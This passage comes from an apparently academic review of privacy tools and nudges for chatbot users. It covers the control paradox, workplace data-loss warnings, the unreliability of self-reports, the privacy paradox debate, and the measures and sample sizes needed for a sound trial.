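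These experiments lasted minutes, so they don't show that typing would still work after a month. It would also be a lot of effort just to send a message. A tool could require typing only for details such as Social Security numbers and highlight the rest.

Changing a warning's appearance or making people type doesn't reduce false alarms. Uppala found that only about a third of Privacy Filter's flags on medical text were correct. A user who stops reading flags from such a detector has correctly learned that most of them are wrong, and would benefit more from better precision than from a new warning color.

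In *The Nudge Puzzle*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2020) tested several kinds of nudge toward secure choices and found in a later follow-up that none had a lasting effect. This is a reason for caution about the students' reports that using the privacy panel had made them more careful afterwards. A tool may have to stay in place to keep working, in which case habituation becomes a problem.

### More control and more disclosure

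Even a tool that people keep using could lead them to disclose more. Two students in the panel study treated one form of protection as a reason to skip another. This resembles the control paradox described by Brandimarte and colleagues, who compare it to research suggesting that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts.

Their evidence comes from three experiments with university students. In the first, they invited 132 students to fill in a 40-question survey for a new campus networking site. Half read that the site would publish everyone's profile. The others read that it would publish a randomly chosen half, which gave them less control over publication but halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. The second group answered 62% of the intrusive questions, compared with 81% in the group whose profiles were certain to appear. Students who cared only about the risk would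 have disclosed more when publication was less likely.

One objection is that students have less reason to fill in a profile that nobody may ever see. The researchers reply that the gap was larger for intrusive questions and that students wrote about as much in response to the open questions, so they had not simply lost interest. That is a fair answer, but students may also have trusted the website less because publishing profiles by lottery is odd.

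The second experiment, with 200 students, added a riskier audience. Some students read that only other students could see the profiles, and others that faculty could see them too. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty would be reading. When it was certain, the audience made less difference. The researchers argue that control over releasing information had distracted students from who would read it. (They call the remaining difference barely significant, with p = 0.052, but the test statistic printed beside it would give a p-value of about 0.39. One of the two is probably a misprint, and either would fit their argument.)

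The third experiment, with the questions about stealing and drug use, also measured the effect of finer control. Students who ticked one box for the whole survey released about 25 percentage points more of their answers than those who gave permission by answering, and students with a separate box for each question released about 36 points more. Differences in stated privacy concern accounted for part of the effect.

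The second experiment repeated the main result of the first, and the researchers report a similar result from a further study that varied which universities could see the profiles. The same team ran all of these studies, using students from one university and surveys whose answers were meant for publication. The studies show that a feeling of control can increase disclosure in that setting, but not how large the effect would be when someone asks a chatbot for help.

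With a chatbot, the paradox could arise because a privacy tool gives users control over what they release but not over what the provider does with it. A user who sees names and phone numbers masked might feel safe enough to add the story of a divorce, which the tool doesn't flag. False beliefs about settings would add to this. Schaub (2025) used a browser extension to compare 195 Facebook users' actual privacy settings with what they thought the settings were. All were wrong about at least one setting, and they often believed their settings were more restrictive than they were.

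How much this matters depends on how much the tool removes. If masking removes a share s of the sensitive details in a message, people would have to type 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many details to cancel the protection. EDIT's users removed 41%, so they would have to type about 70% more. In the first experiment, the number of intrusive questions students answered was about 31% higher when publication was certain than when it was not. An increase of that size would reduce the benefit of masking but not cancel it.

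A training opt-out removes nothing from the message, so any extra sharing adds to what the provider receives. Whether the user is better off depends on whether they fear training more than the copy the provider stores.

The EDIT experiment showed no clear sign of the paradox, but it was not designed to test for it. A proper test would compare how many details people type with and without a tool, counted before any masking. Counting only the details that remain after masking would hide any extra disclosure.

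### Warnings before staff paste company data

An employer can go further than a browser extension because it controls its staff's computers. It can install software that recognizes customer records or source code in a message to a chatbot, then shows a warning or blocks the message. Vendors of this software can count the messages it stops, but that count doesn't measure how much less staff disclose.

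Suppose a company's software blocks 1,000 messages in a month. If 300 were false alarms and 200 were repeated attempts to send the same text, 500 real disclosures remain. If staff then sent 200 of those from their own phones, the software prevented only 300 disclosures, less than a third of the 1,000 reported. The 1,000 also excludes any messages the software failed to detect.

The number of stopped messages can also understate the benefit of warnings. Someone who is warned once and never pastes a customer list again adds only one to the total, however many disclosures the warning prevents. A falling count is therefore ambiguous, because staff may have become more careful or may have moved to a device the software doesn't monitor.

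People also stop for reasons other than understanding the risk. Cranor describes a test of browser security warnings in which most Firefox 3 users heeded every warning because they couldn't work out the four steps needed to get past it. In a log, those people would have counted as successes. In a workplace, the same design would stop harmless messages along with risky ones, and staff who need an answer would have a reason to look for another way to get it.

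Clicks can be a misleading measure of warnings that let staff continue. In the phone trial, participants opened their settings after 42% of nudges but restricted something after only 14%. Similarly, staff who click "Edit message" in a pop-up may still send the customer's details, so an employer would have to compare their first drafts with the messages they sent.

Warnings could be more effective for staff than for home users, because the information often belongs to customers or the company, a breach could get someone fired, and the employer can offer an approved chatbot instead. Grosse and Ebert found in their survey that people already edit sensitive details more often at work than in their leisure time. But staff are also under pressure to finish tasks, and participants in the phone trial explained that a nudge is easy to dismiss when it arrives in the middle of one.

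### What should carry over to chatbots

Longer trials with chatbots are possible. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people spent two weeks using a Chrome extension that asked them to reflect after their everyday conversations with chatbots, and again when they later did something related in Gmail. The sample was very small and the extension was not a privacy tool, but researchers could use the same method to record whether people accept masking suggestions on the first day and on the fourteenth.

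Users' attention to chatbot warnings should also fade with repetition, since this effect doesn't depend on what the warnings are about. Timing should matter for chatbots too. Almuhimedi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the choice it concerned could cancel the notice's effect. This is another reason to warn users when they press send rather than at the start of the chat.

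The success of the phone nudges is most relevant to built-in controls. Once someone blocks an app from reading their location, the app stays blocked, so a nudge has to work only once. Opting out of model training works the same way, so a single well-timed reminder might be enough. Masking has to be repeated in every message, so it depends much more on whether people keep paying attention.

Free text also requires more decisions. A phone user chooses whether a weather app can access their location, while someone pasting a lease into a chatbot may face 87 flagged details. The layout of AppOps suggests a way to reduce the work. Two-thirds of the permissions people restricted after a nudge concerned types of data the nudge hadn't mentioned, possibly because selecting an app showed everything it could access. A chatbot tool could likewise group all the details about one person, so a user masking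 a friend's phone number would also see the friend's address and date of birth.

Phone apps and chatbots may differ most in what users lose by withholding information. In the phone trial, participants reversed only seven of their 394 restrictions, and most apps seem to have worked well enough without the data. Chatbot users often get a better answer immediately when they share more, so nudges that persuade people to block a flashlight app from reading their contacts may not persuade them to leave a diagnosis out of a medical question.

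The Facebook nudges may transfer least well, because they relied on an audience of people the user knew. The woman who wrote the snide remark cancelled it because she saw a colleague's face. A chatbot conversation has no such audience unless the user publishes it. The chatbot can also ask for more information, so a user who masks the landlord's name in the first message may type it in the third, when the chatbot asks who owns the building.

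## How the studies measure awareness and action, and why self-reports mislead

Almuhimedi and colleagues could count protective actions directly because a phone records which permissions its owner has blocked. In a chat, people can protect themselves by masking a name, leaving out a paragraph or not asking the question, and a log of sent messages doesn't show what they decided not to write. Researchers studying chatbots have therefore used the same terms for quite different measures, and have often relied on self-reports.

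### What each study counted

| Tool or study | Awareness | Engagement | Protective action | Residual disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy panel | Remarks on video, survey answers | Use of the panel, from logs and video | Masking, deleting and changing settings, from logs and video | No totals published |
| Rescriber | Interview comments | Use during a recorded session | Details masked per attempt, from the sessions | Only ratings of whether disclosure fell |
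| EDIT | Ratings of understanding | Suggestions used, from logs | Edits to the transcript, from logs | PII per message in the final transcript, from logs |
| CLEAR | Answers about data practices and risks | Use on supplied tasks | What people said they would do | None |
| PrivWeb | Interview comments | Hiding details the tool had missed | No count of "Allow" and "Deny" clicks | Only ratings of protection |
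| Wang and colleagues' rewriting test | A test of what a model could infer | None | Rewriting supplied comments | Whether a model could still make the inference |
| Yan's agent simulation | None | Questions answered, from logs | Unrequested actions blocked, from logs | Whether the agent read private data, from logs |

Casper has no row because its designers tested it without users.

Four of the seven studies did not count what people still revealed. Of the other three, only the EDIT experiment used people's own information. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study rewrote comments by invented authors, and those in Yan's study supervised an agent with an invented bank account.

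Nezhad and colleagues could probably calculate how much disclosure fell with the privacy panel by adding up entries they already have, without running another session. For each student and session, they made a coding sheet that listed the sensitive details in each task and recorded whether the student disclosed, withheld or tried to send them.

The terms in the column headings also mean different things in different studies. Nezhad and colleagues write that all ten students encountered the panel and that this made them aware of the sensitive details in their messages. But three of the ten misunderstood the panel at first, thinking it had already masked everything. Li, Xiao and Li use "engagement" to mean the length of people's interview answers. Their finding that AI suggestions did not reduce engagement means that people who got suggestions wrote about as much as the other groups (17.5 words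 per message, compared with 17.7 without editing). It does not show how many people used the suggestions.

### One message with several scores

Suppose a tenant writes a message containing two names, a phone number, an email address and a bank account number. A privacy panel flags everything except the account number. The tenant opens the panel, masks one name and sends the message.

| Measure | Result |
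|---|---|
| Opened the panel | Yes |
| Masked at least one detail | Yes |
| Share of flagged details masked | 1 of 4 |
| Details remaining, according to the panel's detector | 3 |
| Details actually remaining | 4 of 5 |
| Bank account number protected | No |

A researcher who counts how many people open the panel or mask something would record a success, even though the provider still received most of the information, including the detail most useful to a thief. The tenant's own rating probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since Rescriber's users felt about equally well protected by two detectors with very different recall.

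Even the count of remaining details gives a first name and an account number equal weight. Researchers could weight each type by the harm it could cause, but the students disagreed about whether a street address was sensitive at all. Reporting each type separately avoids the need for weights.

### What ten students can show

Three results from the panel study are eight out of ten, but they don't all refer to the same students. Without the panel, eight students (all except P1 and P8) showed no sign of considering privacy. With it, eight (all except P8 and P10) masked at least one detail and explored the built-in controls.

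The clearest comparison is for masking, which none of the ten students did without the panel and eight did with it. The exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from about 44% to 97%. The panel could therefore prompt fewer than half of such students to mask anything, or nearly all of them.

The zero is uncertain too. If a share p of similar students would mask details without a panel, the chance that none of ten would do so is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is about 31%, the upper end of the interval. So the study can't rule out that more than a quarter of such students already mask details without help.

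Because the same students took part in both sessions, an exact paired test can check whether chance could explain the change. The test excludes the two students who masked nothing either time. If the sessions made no difference, each of the other eight would have been equally likely to mask only in the first session or only in the second. The chance of all eight changing in the same direction would then be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

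That result depends on what counts as protection.

| Measure | Students without the panel | Students with the panel | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked at least one detail | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Masked or deliberately left out a detail | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Used a built-in control | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Sent none of the six flagged types | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |

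The first two rows differ because P1 had already left out some email headers without the panel. The result in the last row worsened because P8, who barely used the chatbot, sent flagged details only in the second session. The study therefore gives good evidence that more students took some protective step, but no clear evidence that more of them withheld everything. The last row is a strict test, since someone who masks 50 details but sends one first name fails it.

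A small p-value also can't rule out an effect of session order. It shows that something other than chance probably changed between the sessions, but that could be the panel, practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose. The confidence intervals also apply only to students like these ten, who studied computer science at one university and answered a poster.

Nezhad and colleagues ran no such tests. They stopped recruiting when new sessions no longer revealed new behaviors or reasons. That is a sensible rule for learning why people mask details, but estimating how many people do so takes a larger sample. If the true rate is about 80%, researchers would need around 60 people to measure it to within 10 percentage points.

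### What people can report accurately

*Asking for a Friend* (2018), a study of how people respond to software update messages, notes three familiar problems with asking about security habits: people have trouble remembering what they did, they have trouble predicting what they would do, and they shape their answers to suit whoever they think is asking. All three could affect the evidence on chatbots. UK survey respondents had to remember how often they edited sensitive details, CLEAR's users predicted that they would delete them, and Rescriber's users rated the tool in front of its makers.

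Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017), in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, measured how closely self-reports match behavior by recording what 122 people did on their computers for six weeks and surveying them about it. Only a fairly small number of behaviors correlated at all with people's answers, mostly ones that require a specific action at regular intervals. The researchers suggest that many security behaviors don't stand out enough for people to report them accurately, because security is rarely their reason for using the computer.

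By this standard, people are unlikely to report accurately on removing names from prompts, because they do it irregularly, in the middle of another task, and may not think of it as a privacy measure. Opting out of model training is more specific, but someone may have done it only once, two years ago. The true share of UK leisure users who always edit sensitive details may therefore be far above or below the 20% who said they did.

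Even if self-reports correlated well with behavior, the percentages could still be wrong. If everyone claimed to edit twice as many messages as they did, the people who claimed the most would still be the ones who edited the most, and the correlation would be perfect.

People can accurately report something specific they have just done. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot and were then asked whether they had given it false information. The researchers took 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they hadn't, and checked what they could, mainly by comparing ages, countries and similar facts with Prolific's records. Of the 61 people they could check, 57 had answered that question truthfully. But the question came minutes after the conversation, and people are likely to remember deliberately inventing an age.

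Questionnaires can also predict some behavior. In *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016) tested a scale of security intentions and found that people who scored high on its awareness questions were better at identifying phishing. That supports using such a scale to compare groups, but not using one person's score to estimate how many phone numbers they paste into ChatGPT.

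### Questions that prompt concern

A survey about privacy reminds people of privacy, which may change their answers. Braunstein, Granka and Staddon (2011), in *Indirect Content Privacy Surveys*, tested this with three versions of a survey about emails, photos, purchase records and other online content. The mildest version was described to people as a study of how important these things are in daily life. The strongest mentioned phishing and fraud, asked people to keep privacy risks in mind, and repeated the reminder in two of the questions. For each kind of content, 200 people answered each version.

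The share of people willing to show most or all of their purchase records to close friends and family was 41% lower with the strongest wording than with the mildest. With stronger wording, people were even slightly more likely to say they would go back to a restaurant for a forgotten printout of online news, which the researchers had included as an example of non-private content. Answers about how disruptive losing access to the content would be showed no such trend, so the warnings seem to have affected answers about exposure in particular.

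Braunstein and colleagues conclude that mentioning sensitivity leads people to exaggerate their concern. The warnings could instead have reminded people of risks they care about, in which case the milder wording understated their concern. The researchers think this explains little, because privacy was already in the news so often. But someone can know about fraud in general without thinking of it when a survey asks about receipts. The researchers concede that no true level of concern exists to check the answers against, and recommend comparing how people rank different kinds of content, since the rankings changed less with the wording.

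The same problem affects chatbot surveys. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but they were responding to a question about sensitivity. Their ranking of chats as more sensitive than emails and less sensitive than phone calls is probably more reliable than the 82% figure.

A list of possible answers can inflate reported awareness even more directly. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked 41 people which of three privacy risks they were aware of, such as being identified from their writing style, and 71% ticked at least two. When the researchers asked in an open question why sharing information with a chatbot could be risky, only six people mentioned that it could reveal someone's identity. The questions weren't identical, but ticking a listed risk is easier than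 thinking of one. Both kinds of question are useful if researchers keep the results separate, because a privacy panel needs people to recognize risks, while protecting yourself without one requires thinking of them unprompted.

### What privacy scales capture

Researchers often combine several such questions into a privacy scale and treat the total as a measure of one thing, usually concern. Colnago, Cranor and colleagues (2022), in *Is It a Concern or a Preference?*, tested whether people understand the questions that way. They took 30 statements from established scales and wrote 39 of their own. US participants rated how well each statement fit each of six categories: attitude, preference, concern, expectation, decision and behavior.

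None of the 69 statements captured just one construct. Participants often saw statements meant to measure concern as descriptions of a preference. Someone may prefer that a company not keep their chats without being concerned about what happens if it does. A researcher who mistakes that preference for concern will expect them to act on it, and will see a contradiction when they don't.

Even a plain statement can be hard to classify. One questionnaire about chatbots asked people whether they agreed with the statement "it usually bothers me when online companies ask me for personal information". People might agree because they worry about misuse, because filling in forms annoys them, or because they have a general view of how companies ought to behave, and only the first is much of a reason to mask a name.

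Colnago and colleagues found that some statements convey their intended meaning better than others, so careful wording helps. Their study tested how people interpret questions but didn't measure what people do. A scale that mixes concern and preference might still predict masking, but researchers couldn't tell which of the two was responsible.

### Knowledge, perceived risk and disclosure

If people disclose too much because they don't know the risks, those who know more should disclose less. Ive and colleagues looked for this by having 41 participants each answer ten questions from a chatbot and ten in an online form. Each set of questions was about a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine, and the chatbot and the form covered different topics. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (withholding) to 2 (giving more than the question asked for).

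People who said they were cautious, or who seemed to know about privacy, were not reliably careful in their answers. Of the twelve conversations from people who said they normally reveal little to chatbots or conceal who they are, five contained short, guarded answers, four were open and natural, and three mixed the two. Open answers often came from people who seemed to have technical or legal knowledge of privacy. The researchers suggest that experts may be overconfident or tired of the subject.

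A handful of conversations is too little evidence for that explanation. The researchers had also told participants that the study was about privacy, that the chatbot ran locally, and that they would anonymize everything and share nothing with AI companies. Someone who understands data protection could reasonably be less careful under those conditions. The study shows that people who describe themselves as careful aren't careful in every setting, but it can't show that their knowledge fails to protect them when they use ChatGPT.

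The same participants also disclosed more to the chatbot (an average score of 15 out of 20) than on the form (12). A single score for privacy concern could not have predicted both results.

Feeling safe is no better a guide to what people disclose than knowledge is. In Zhan and colleagues' randomized experiment, people disclosed considerably more to one of the chatbots designed to elicit personal information than to an ordinary chatbot. Yet they rated it the least risky of the eliciting chatbots and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. Measuring only perceived risk and trust would have missed most of the difference. In the EDIT experiment, too, two groups felt equally confident, but one left far more PII in its transcripts.

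### The privacy paradox debate

These mismatches resemble the privacy paradox, an idea that predates today's chatbots. In 2011, Braunstein and colleagues pointed to people who published their purchases on a website called Blippy or exchanged personal information for coupons, while surveys found that over 70% of users were concerned about online tracking.

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes two common responses to this evidence. Some people conclude from the behavior that the public doesn't value privacy much, and often argue for less privacy regulation. Others reply that biases and manipulative design distort behavior, so it doesn't show what people want.

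Solove argues that the privacy paradox rests on faulty logic. These studies compare people's general attitudes with their decisions about particular data in a particular setting. A tenant who says in a survey that privacy matters and then pastes a lease into ChatGPT has made a judgment about one document. That judgment may be unwise, but it doesn't contradict the tenant's general view or show that they place no value on privacy.

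Other research gives this argument some support. Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, found that consumers still have strong expectations of privacy after disclosing information. Disclosing something to a company therefore doesn't mean accepting whatever the company does with it. Many of Tran and colleagues' respondents likewise used ChatGPT for health advice but disapproved of most of the ways third parties might receive their chats.

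General attitudes predict specific answers poorly even when both come from questionnaires. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models background information on 1,000 participants in earlier studies and had the models predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and people's stated privacy attitudes were often not the most useful information. They attribute this to a gap between attitudes and behavior, but the behavior was also self-reported, such as how often someone said they gave chatbots their name or phone number. The result fits Solove's point about general and specific questions at least as well, and some of the errors may be due to the models themselves.

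Solove's objection is weaker when the statement and the choice concern the same thing. This is nearly the case in Yan's simulation, where participants often allowed actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. That gap can't come from comparing a broad attitude with a narrow decision. Participants may have changed their minds for a good reason once they saw the request in context, or they may have clicked without thinking.

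In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) offers another explanation, based on an online field experiment: uncertainty about risk drives behavior that only looks inconsistent. This is plausible for chatbots, because nobody can tell the tenant how likely a particular phone number is to leak or what would happen if it did. A person can worry about a leak without knowing whether avoiding it is worth ten minutes of editing. If Cofone is right, a tool that explains risks would help only if it also gave people some sense of how likely they are, which CLEAR's lists of possible consequences don't do.

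Mismatches may also go in the opposite direction. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, examined people who dismiss privacy in surveys but still protect it. They may protect it out of habit, or use an ad blocker because they dislike ads. Random questionnaire errors would also produce mismatches in both directions, so poor measurement could explain part of the gap.

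Solove's argument rules out the common inference that people who send personal details to chatbots must not care about privacy. It doesn't settle how often people send a specific detail that they would have removed if they had noticed it or if removing it had been easier. That question is narrower but matters more for privacy tools. Researchers can answer it by asking people about the detail itself, but not by surveying their general concern about privacy.

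### How a study changes what it observes

Watching people avoids the problems of memory and vague questions, but it creates others. As in the panel study, participants who work with supplied documents have little to lose by disclosing. They also have less to lose by masking than they would at home, because they don't depend on the chatbot's answer. The first effect would increase disclosure and the second would reduce it, and nobody has measured which is larger. Role-play also requires people to guess what someone else would consider private. P7, asked to act as a financial advisor handling complaints, said "I'm not a financial advisor actually" and wasn't sure what would be most sensitive.

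Thinking aloud lets researchers hear reasons that logs don't record. It may also prompt some of those reasons, since a student who has to keep talking while a panel lists dates of birth will probably mention them. It also makes silence hard to interpret. Nezhad and colleagues found no evidence that eight students considered privacy in the first session, but a student who briefly thought about it, decided not to bother and said nothing would look the same on video as one who never thought about it.

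Being watched can make people more careful, because they want to seem responsible, or lead them to bring less revealing material, as Rescriber's participants apparently did. Being watched also affects who takes part. One person withdrew from Ive and colleagues' study because it made them uncomfortable. Studies of disclosure will tend to lose such cautious people, even though their behavior would be informative.

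Researchers can also lose participants when they clean their data. Li, Xiao and Li excluded people who answered most of the interview questions with a word or two, and Zhan and colleagues excluded 30 who had barely interacted with their chatbot. Both rules remove people who only wanted the payment. But people who don't want to tell a chatbot much also give short answers, so the remaining participants may disclose more than average.

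Hiding a study's purpose makes people less likely to change their behavior to suit the researcher. Zhan and colleagues told participants only that they wanted to learn about their experience with a chatbot, then explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. In the panel study, the opening survey could have revealed the purpose. Asking its questions only at the end would have hidden the purpose better, but would not have shown what students believed beforehand. A larger study could give the opening survey to a random half of the participants. This would measure prior beliefs in that half, hide the purpose better from the other half, and show whether the survey itself changes behavior.

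### Measures for a sound trial

A trial of a privacy tool in people's own chats would need to measure more than whether they used it.

| What to measure | How | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Details typed | Count them before any masking, with and without the tool | People may type more when they feel protected |
| Details sent | Count them in the final message, separately for each type | This is what the provider receives |
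| Details the tool missed | Use a different detector and check a sample by hand | The tool can't count its own omissions |
| Facts a model can infer | Have several models guess them from the sent messages | Masking names may leave other clues |
| Awareness | Ask people which details a recent message contained, and check | Ratings show only how aware people feel |
| Usefulness | Record repeated questions and whether people got what they needed | A tool that ruins answers won't stay installed |
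| Avoidance | Ask about other devices and chatbots, and check where possible | Disclosure may move instead of falling |

The awareness question reminds participants about privacy, so researchers should ask only some of them or save it for the end. The people who check messages by hand shouldn't know which group a message came from. Recording the first and last weeks separately would also help, since attention to repeated warnings fades.

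Researchers normally have to collect sensitive details to count them, which would discourage the people whose behavior matters most from taking part. Software on participants' computers could do most of the counting and send the researchers only totals by type. The researchers would still need some real messages to check the software's accuracy, but they could ask for separate consent to read these and let participants remove any they wanted to keep private.

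Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample. If half of users without a tool send at least one high-risk detail in a month, and the tool reduces this to 30%, each group needs about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2²). If the tool reduces the share only to 40%, each group needs about 385. Both figures assume that nobody drops out, so researchers would have to recruit more people and should check whether those who leave do so because the tool annoyed them.
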